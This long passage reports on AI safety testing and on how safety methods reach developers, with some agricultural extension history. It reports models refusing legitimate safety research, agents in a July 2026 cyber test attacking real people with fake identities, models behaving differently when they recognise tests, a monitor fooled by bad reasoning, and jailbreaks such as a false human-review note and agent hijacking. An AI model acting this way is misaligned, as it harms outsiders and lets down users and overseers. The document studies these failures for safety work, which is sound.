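The developer then gathers evidence, for example through red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make the system fail. It can also test the system on a fixed set of harmful requests, which is easy to repeat after every change, although the developer may have tuned its filter to those requests. AI programs can also search for weaknesses automatically. UK AISI wants third parties either to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Outside evidence has already proved useful, since government testers have found ways past the safeguards of leading models before release.

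The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because attackers learn new methods. The developer might repeat its tests every three months, and also whenever it retrains the model or someone publishes a new way to get past similar filters.

Finally, the developer judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirement now and will continue to meet it. UK AISI recommends showing this explanation to outside reviewers and suggests publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

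Stating the requirement before the evaluation makes a bad result harder to explain away, as setting a risk threshold in advance does. But the developer writes the requirement and makes the final judgement. If the requirement is easy, the evaluation will succeed, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell that the requirement was easy.

### Comparing a method with a control

A developer can meet its own requirement without knowing which of its safety measures were responsible. Other developers need to know this before they adopt any of those measures. To find out, testers need to compare the model with a control, which is the same model without the measure being tested.

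In a proper comparison, testers make two copies of one model. They apply the safety method to one and give the other the same amount of ordinary training, so that extra training alone can't explain a difference. Both copies get the same tasks, and the graders don't know which copy produced which answers. Last year's model is a poor control for this year's because developers usually change the training data, the amount of training and the filters together.

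The tasks should be held out, meaning that nobody used them while developing the method. A model trained to refuse 500 particular requests will probably refuse those 500. Testers learn more by changing a request's subject or language, or by placing it halfway through a long task.

Institutes also have to measure how much the method reduces a model's usefulness, since a model that refuses everything will pass any test for harmful answers. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, tests for this and reports that many models tended either to refuse harmless chemistry broadly or to answer requests about controlled and dangerous substances. If a new filter cuts harmful answers from 10% to 5% of dangerous requests but raises refusals of legitimate ones from 2% to 12%, then on a day with 1,000 dangerous requests and 100,000 legitimate ones, it would stop 50 harmful answers and refuse 10,000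 more legitimate requests. That might be worthwhile for a filter on questions about nerve agents but not for one on questions about household bleach.

A method that works on one company's model can fail on another's, perhaps because it relied on something in the first company's training. So testers should repeat the comparison on models from other developers. This is fairly easy for filters, because a developer can switch them off. It is much harder for alignment training, because testers would need several companies to supply versions of their models from before that training. Testers can use open-weight models instead, but a method that works on those may not work on the most capable closed models.

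UK AISI's published tests of frontier models mostly compare finished products. They are good evidence of which model behaves worse, but weaker evidence of which method made the difference, which a developer would need to know to copy that method.

### How many trials are enough

A filter that blocks all 300 attacks in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero. A filter that lets through one attack in 200 on average would block all 300 about 22% of the time.

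Testers can calculate the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. If the filter fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it withstands all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 0.99%, which is called the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

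If a system had a million uses a day and every use were an attack of the kind tested, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. If only one use in a thousand were an attack, there would be ten failures a day, which may still be too many if one successful attack could cause a disaster. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to ten per million attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

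Comparing two versions of a model also takes more trials than most people would guess. Say a model takes forbidden actions in 10% of runs and a new method lowers this to 5%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want at least an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a real one. Those two choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for the number of runs each version needs:

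(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

With only 100 runs of each version, testers would miss this improvement nearly three-quarters of the time. They need even more runs when the behaviour is rarer. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, also a halving, takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

These calculations assume that trials are independent and resemble real use. Attackers break the second assumption because they adapt. When one approach fails, they try another, and if they find one that works, they can reuse and share it. The filter may then fail close to 100% of the time against that approach, however well it did against the 300 attempts that testers chose in advance. The time a skilled team takes to first get past the filter is therefore often a better measure than the share of attempts the filter blocks.

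Similar tasks violate the assumption of independence. If the 300 attempts are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the filter treats all ten wordings alike, testers have in effect run only 30 trials. The upper bound is then about 10%, ten times what it would be for 300 independent trials. Usually the wording matters a little, so a common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wordings per question and *r* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With ten wordings and an *r* of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones.

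### DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the US institute, CAISSI, to develop *DualChem*, a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions that tests whether models refuse the right things. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, older tests focused on openly harmful requests, while DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. For instance, the same synthesis procedure might produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

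Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally got about half right, and the best got about 67%. They often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. They did not refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, though the researchers had expected them to.

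This suggests that developers could reduce harm by refusing different questions, without refusing more often overall. *CyberDualEval* (2026) also found, in cybersecurity, that models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. It has 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each in three phases that run from analysing the weakness to producing a working exploit. It scores how much of the remaining work towards misuse a model's answer would save an attacker.

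Scale produced the figures itself and has an interest in showing that governments need more tests like this one. The accuracy scores are also weak evidence of uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. To measure uplift directly, testers would have to give novices a task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Scale keeps the questions secret, which protects the scores but makes it harder for outside chemists to check whether the questions are good.

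### Tests of how models behave

One of UK AISI's alignment tests checks whether AI models sabotage their work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. In each scenario, the assistant had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, and could deliberately do the work badly. Another AI model played the users and supplied the results of the assistant's actions.

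To see what made a difference, the researchers varied the purpose of the work, the type of task, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether it was changing itself or another model. For example, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and they refused about as often when the research concerned another model. They therefore seem to have objected more to the purpose of the research than to the threat of being replaced.

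An AI grader flagged a small number of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues reported no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but noted that a model that sabotages only when it is very confident of getting away with it would have passed.

The refusals show that a safety method can make a model less useful on tasks its designers might not test. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help an institute researcher format text for the study because the research involved deception. If alignment training makes models less likely to help with alignment research, it will make some safety work harder.

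### The live actions of July 2026

UK AISI found striking evidence about alignment by accident while testing hacking ability. In July 2026, it was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but acknowledged that several had come close.

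Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This should not be treated as the model's normal rate. The runs were not independent, since one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The institute had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. These errors don't fully explain the actions, because some agents took them even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because the institute had thought that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

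The incident is hard to dismiss as an artefact of a simulation because it involved real people and a real software project. But those people had not agreed to take part, and no institute could justify repeating the test. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. These changes make its tests safer but will probably make some less realistic.

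### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the most serious case in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

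With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Interviewing a model therefore can't establish that it is aligned. Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where they had said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check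 this.

The same team wanted to know whether the July attack was an isolated event. It used an AI model to produce 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran them on eight models. Each exercise had a permitted target and a chance to attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main stated reason for not doing so |
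|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

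The high failure rates are enough to show that the July attack was not an isolated event, but the low rates need more careful interpretation. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. But the researchers ran 100 scenarios three times each, so if a model tends to act the same way on each run of a scenario, the bound is closer to 3%.

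GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, so it might do worse in an easier environment. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the end of the test in 153 of its 200 runs. The marking may also contain errors, because Opus 5, one of the models under test, ran the simulations and classified the results.

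### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may do things to them that it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also look safer than it is if it recognises that its conduct is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use.

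Both problems affect the table. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Even if it was right, its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often. The fall from 60% to 1% or less could mean that Anthropic improved its models' alignment, or that the newer models are better at spotting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which matters more.

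Counting how often a model mentions a test does not reliably measure its awareness of being tested. In the sabotage study, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of testing in 12.7% of cases when it answered without extended reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models to tell test records from records of real work, the early Opus 4.5 did slightly better. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

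Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by making them more realistic. Souly and colleagues imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by copying its tools and the pattern of its requests. They ran ordinary programming tasks in this imitation and asked models which of two records came from the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained much easier to recognise, because they put the model in sensitive, high-stakes situations that seldom come up in ordinary work. Imitating the software better doesn't fix that, and any test of rare and dangerous situations will probably have the same weakness.

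Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often for poor reasons, such as a project file showing that the maintainer used AI tools. Good behaviour deserves less trust when a model may have recognised the test. An institute can therefore raise an alarm based on these tests more confidently than it can declare that an alignment method has worked.

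### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to help people use test results to make decisions, such as whether to release a model. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

A developer might claim that offering its model to the public will not noticeably raise the risk of a major cyber attack. It would break this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each: that getting past the safeguards takes a skilled team at least 100 hours, that few dangerous groups would make the effort, that the developer would detect and repair a new weakness within days, and that nobody will steal the model. A reviewer could then see, more easily than from separate test scores, that red-team results support the first claim while the second is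 an educated guess, and could ask what happens to the conclusion if the guess is wrong.

A safety case can only cover dangers that its writers have thought of, and it can go out of date. For example, UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its own cyber tests with earlier models. It admitted after July that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. If it had written the judgement down as a safety case with a review date, someone might have caught the problem sooner, but they would still have had to doubt an assumption that had held for years.

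The writer's interests can also distort the argument. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will look harder for reasons to release it than for reasons to wait. Outside reviewers can correct some of this bias if they see the underlying evidence and have time to run their own tests.

A safety case's least visible weakness is in how it combines several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, and examines how far different techniques share those conditions. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

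Anthropic found a likely case of shared failure in one of its own incidents with Mythos 5. The model had justified its actions with bad reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that an automated monitor checking its work afterwards would probably have accepted the justification. The error that led the model to act would also have hidden the action from the monitor. A safety case that multiplied the model's and the monitor's failure rates would have made the system look much safer than it was.

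## How tested methods reach developers

A test makes AI safer only if a developer changes something because of it. Most directly, testers privately report a fault to a company, the company repairs it, and the testers try again. Institutes also try to reach many developers at once through guidance, free software, grants and standards. The evidence that private reports change what companies do is much better than the evidence for these broader methods, but a private report mostly helps the company that receives it.

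### From a finding to a repair

In July 2025 the US institute, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

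CAISI staff first thought attackers couldn't use these flaws because OpenAI's other protections would stop them. The staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

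UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 with the safeguards against biological misuse and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so they could see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

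UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for instance where harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the models that sort harmful content from harmless. According to CEPA's article, OpenAI fixed all the vulnerabilities before it released GPT-5. OpenAI itself claimed less, listing kinds of repair but not how many reports led to one or how long each took.

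An engineer can find the faulty lines in ordinary software, change them and check the result the same day. Fixing a classifier takes longer because it learned its behaviour from examples and has no faulty line to correct. The company has to retrain it, check that it now catches the attack in other wordings and hasn't started to block biology students, and then have testers attack it again.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack encoded a harmful conversation so that the filters didn't recognise it, and Anthropic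 redesigned the whole safeguard to handle attacks of that type. Anthropic didn't say how long the repairs took. At least one problem was still open at publication. The testers had built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its filters.

The evidence that these repairs worked comes mostly from the later rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that by the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and that the testers set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is better evidence than a high score on a fixed list of attacks, because the testers kept adapting. But OpenAI did not publish the number of warnings or the hours the testers needed, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the attacks had become.

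The companies are also the only public source for what they repaired. Both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. UK AISI confirmed the collaboration in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* but, like NIST, referred readers to the companies for details. Both companies chose which findings to describe and had an interest in appearing responsive, and neither described a finding that it had rejected. Their claims to have made repairs are still believable, because the institutes could have objected to an invented repair but instead referred readers to the accounts.

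Publication can help other developers a little. Anyone who runs a filter can now check whether a false claim of human review gets past it. But the companies sensibly left out the details of the more serious attacks, and a developer with a different filter would have to work out its own fix.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse a model for nuclear purposes. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic said that it was already using the classifier on conversations with Claude and would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. Another developer could then build something similar with the NNSA's help. The announcement does not show whether any other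 company has adopted the method.

### Guidance, software and other shared channels

There is very little evidence that the channels reaching the most developers have changed how those developers train, test or release models. Downloads, citations and memberships show only that someone obtained a tool, knew of a document or signed up. To show a change in practice, a developer would have to name something it now does differently, and preferably let an outsider check.

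In its voluntary guidance on misuse, NIST asks developers of powerful general-purpose models to manage the risk throughout a model's life. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. It appears never to have finished the guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the second consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no later step. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the guidance a draft.

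The clearest evidence is of industry influencing NIST. The AI Alliance, a group that supports open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. Such consultation can make guidance more practical, and developers may be more willing to follow advice they helped write. It can also produce guidance that recommends little beyond what developers already do.

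CAISSI has stopped publishing its research but is still writing guidance. On 24 November 2026 it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February ("SI" stands for super intelligence). It may be easier to tell whether developers follow guidance on measuring uplift than guidance on managing risk, because a developer can publish its test design and others can compare it with the guidance.

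A month or so earlier, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, stop it, confirm that it is contained before agents resume work, and notify the government. It will be hard to tell how much difference these practices make, because a developer that follows them in 2027 may have been doing so anyway. Anthropic, for example, had already announced its own changes after that summer's incidents.

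Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024, is free software for building and running tests of AI models. A test in Inspect has a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer that marks the results. A tester can write a test once and run it on models from different companies with little extra work. Using Inspect requires much less of a developer than following guidance does. The developer can install it and run it on its own computers without telling the institute.

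That privacy makes Inspect easy to adopt but makes adoption hard to measure. Download counts include students and automated systems that fetch a new copy every time they run. METR provides better evidence of use, because it moved its tests of long tasks from its own software to Inspect. But METR is an evaluator. A developer that switched to Inspect would change how it tests but might still do nothing about a bad result. Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reported the release of Dioptra, NIST's own free package for testing how AI software withstands attacks.

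The US consortium has an even weaker record. It began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. Members help shape NIST's work on measurement in return for their contributions. In the launch statements that NIST collected, BP, the Cleveland Clinic and a company that provides mental health care for children expressed support. Many members use AI but don't train frontier models, so they couldn't apply most alignment methods. Civic Hacker, a small software company, made one of the more concrete offers, promising staff, software, prototypes and memos.

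When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it dropped "Safety" from the name and said that the group would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). One of the six new task groups works on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported at the time that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members have since commented on the October practices for AI incidents, but that isn't evidence that any of them changed their own procedures.

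The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, gives researchers grants for alignment work that developers may later use. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined its funders. OpenAI said that its support complemented its internal alignment work, in a statement in Security On Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A company that pays for research probably takes more interest in it than one that merely joins a consortium. But paying doesn't commit the company to using the results, and developers seldom describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they have used them.

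Technical standards are written specifications that many organisations agree to use, for example on how to test or document a product. Developers can follow them, and auditors and customers can check products against them. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) complained that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lacked detail on how to combine security and safety work, and that the EU's AI Act set outcomes without explaining how to reach them. OpenAI has helped to found the Appia Foundation to fill such gaps. Appia plans to write open specifications that turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This could save developers much of the work of interpreting standards, but it also lets a company help to design the assessment that it will later have to pass.

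The international network of institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*. In its joint tests, several institutes give the same tasks to the same model and compare the scores. The first, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. If the model scores 60% at one institute and 75% at another, the institutes can look for the cause in their methods, such as how they worded the questions or marked the answers.

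The institutes benefit most from these exercises, because they learn whether their measurements agree. Developers could benefit later if ten governments accepted one test result instead of each asking for its own test.

### Why HTTPS spread

Website encryption is an example of a safety method that spread to millions of organisations. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so that someone on the same Wi-Fi network can't read a password or alter a page. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. For years, most site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and repeat the process when it expired, so many owners of small sites didn't bother.

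Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service backed by Mozilla and others, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. To get one, a site's owner runs a small program on the site's server. The program requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a code that the program must place at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, the person asking must control the site, so it issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. The secret key that protects the site's traffic never leaves the server.

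The service therefore removed most of the cost and labour, and owners didn't have to trust an outsider with a secret. About 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted around the end of 2015, and about 80% were by early 2020.

Free certificates were only part of the reason that websites adopted encryption. Google gave encrypted sites a small advantage in its search rankings from 2014, and in July 2018 its Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Free certificates and this pressure probably depended on each other. Browser makers could hardly have put a warning on millions of small sites while encryption cost money and took effort to set up, and many owners wouldn't have installed even a free certificate without some pressure.

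Some AI safety methods are easier for developers to adopt than others. Test software such as Inspect is among the easiest, since it is free, ready to use and doesn't require a developer to reveal its model. A shared list of known jailbreaks would also be easy to use. A filter is harder to pass on, because each developer has to adjust it to its own model and accept the added expense or loss of performance. Alignment training is harder still, because a developer may have to change a training process that it regards as one of its most valuable secrets. Institutes can't include tests with classified questions in a free public package.

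AI also lacks anything like the browser warning, since customers can't see how carefully a developer tested its model.

### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, is an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and increase its profits within about a year. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, though Jan Leike, who worked on the method at OpenAI, estimated that it made up 5–20% of the total cost of one version of GPT-3.

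Other methods may be profitable too. Tools for examining a model's internal activity could help engineers find ordinary faults as well as signs of deception. A developer can make a model easier to supervise by having it break difficult questions into small steps that people can check. Customers who have to defend their conclusions, such as medical researchers, may pay extra for answers they can check.

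Companies can only choose among the methods they know about. A start-up that plans a few months ahead won't spend long looking for a method that improves both safety and revenue, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. A public institute could look for such methods, measure their effects on safety and revenue, and publish the figures, much as farm advisers show neighbours the yield from a demonstration plot. It would have to measure the two effects separately, because otherwise any profitable feature could pass as a safety method.

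### Which alignment work should public bodies promote?

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a 2023 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that governments and charities should favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases a model's usefulness. Public funding for work that mainly makes models more useful might just replace money companies would have spent anyway. They defined alignment broadly, as how far a system acts as its developer intended, so their argument also covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

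An early version of GPT-4 shows how a model can be useful without being safe. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users, and only later trained it to avoid harm. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating particular leaders in the field. The first round of training had made it better at doing what users asked, even when they asked for something terrible. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version.

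Guest and colleagues described four ways in which promoting alignment can backfire. They didn't try to rank these rigorously, but the one they thought most likely to do harm is that alignment work can speed up AI in general more than it improves safety. This can happen when researchers discover something that also helps developers build more capable models. One remedy is to share some findings only with groups working to reduce risks, and Guest and colleagues thought national institutes might be well placed to organise this. An institute that did this would publish less, so fewer developers would learn of its methods.

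Alignment work can also create false confidence. Training might remove only the faults that people notice, and a company or government could then drop other precautions. Guest and colleagues recommended outside audits, honest statements about whether a method will still work on more capable models, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

Guest and colleagues called another problem the "dangerous valley", in which a model becomes safe enough for its developer to want to release it but is still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose a developer would earn £100 million from a release and lose £500 million if the model caused a serious accident. It will release the model if it thinks the chance of an accident is below 20%. Suppose also that the accident would do £10 billion of harm and that the release is worth £200 million to society as a whole. The release is worthwhile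 for society only if the chance is below 2%. A method that lowers the chance from 30% to 10% makes the model safer, but it also leads the developer to release a model that it would otherwise have kept back. The expected harm from that release is £1 billion, five times its benefit to society. Guest and colleagues suggested licences as one remedy, so that a regulator could block such a release.

An aligned model may still do what someone with bad intentions asks. Better alignment doesn't prevent this, so governments have to keep the most capable systems away from such people or make misuse harder and riskier.

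Guest and colleagues still expected public support for alignment to be very beneficial if institutions dealt with these problems. Their advice is hard to apply because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful, and nobody has a good way to measure the ratio of these gains before the research is done. An institute that follows the advice and relies on persuasion will also find it harder to get developers to adopt its methods, because companies often have little commercial reason to use the work they neglect.

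### Small and open-weight developers

The largest companies have their own safety teams and can build most of the tools they need, but they lack access to classified knowledge about weapons and to skilled attackers who haven't worked on the product. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards, in addition to its work with UK AISI. That is nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A company with 20 employees can't do that much testing, and it may have nobody able to understand a detailed vulnerability report and repair the fault within a day.

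Smaller developers need finished tools, shared tests and advice on which few precautions matter most. Many of them adapt a model that another company trained, so they also need to know what that company did and didn't test. One of the consortium's task groups works on documentation cards, which might help if developers fill them in honestly.

In July 2026 NIST also started a testing programme open to any organisation or individual that accepts its rules. Developers submit a model, NIST runs it on data they haven't seen, and they learn how it compares with others. But according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are meant to measure how well models perform. A small developer could learn that its model is good at genomics without learning whether it would help someone misuse that knowledge.

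Developers of open-weight models, whatever their size, can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI can repair ChatGPT Agent for every user because the product runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A company that has published its model's weights can release a better version, but other companies may have retrained the old one and built products on it. Anyone running the model can also remove a separate filter. Testing before release therefore matters more for these developers, and they have more use for methods that change the model itself, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

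They also have no established way to spread news of a fault. Software companies use public lists that number each known security flaw, so anyone who runs the program can check whether they need an update. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat found no comparable system for tracking and repairing safety problems in publicly available models, and often no clear owner responsible for a model after its release. They also pointed out that safety problems are harder to list than security flaws, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and their views change. An institute that finds a dangerous fault in a widely copied model can tell the original developer but may have no way to reach most of the people running it.

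## What extension services achieved in farming and manufacturing

Extension is a public service that carries tested methods from researchers to producers through advice and demonstration. The United States built the best-known example for its farmers in the early twentieth century, and governments have since tried versions of it in factories and in poorer countries. Extension agents, like the staff of an AI safety institute, have to persuade private producers who are free to ignore them.

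### Stations, specialists and county agents

Congress began by funding research. The Hatch Act of 1887 gave each state $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station, a research centre attached to the state's agricultural college. Schweikhardt argues in *The Role of Nonmonetary Values in Induced Institutional Innovation* that this decentralised system came from a compromise between the values of scientists, legislators and farmers.

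Station staff then had to please farmers who wanted quick answers, federal officials who wanted original science, and college presidents who wanted teachers. The historian Charles Rosenberg described a long fight by federal officials to stop the presidents from spending station money and staff time on ordinary teaching. In 1906 Congress doubled the federal funds and reserved the new money for original research, so someone else would have to take the results to farmers.

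Congress paid for agricultural extension through the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. Each state received $10,000 outright and had to match any further federal money from sources within the state, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *The History of Extension* (2002). *The Agricultural Extension Model* divides the finished system into research stations, specialists at state universities and county agents who worked with farmers.

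Farmers' questions could also reach researchers through this system. If a farmer's corn kept falling over in the wind, the county agent could look at the field and ask a specialist at the university. If the specialist didn't know the answer either, the experiment station could plant a trial, and the agent could later try the result on a local farm. Early agents needed this support because they often had little technical training and kept meeting problems they couldn't solve. *State Agricultural Experiment Stations*, an account of the present system by the federal agency NIFA, still describes station research as the source of what extension staff teach.

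### The farm at Terrell

The Smith-Lever Act was based on methods that Seaman Knapp, a former college president who worked for the US Department of Agriculture, had developed in the South. He had first used demonstration to attract settlers to Louisiana. Northern farmers refused to buy land there because local people told them it was poor, so Knapp offered good terms to one experienced farmer in each township. Thousands more came once they saw the crops.

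The department later set up its own demonstration farms with paid managers. Knapp decided these would change few minds, because any farmer could say he would do as well with government money. According to *A History of Agricultural Extension Work*, which the department published in 1928, he concluded that farmers had to do the demonstrations themselves, on their own land and under ordinary conditions.

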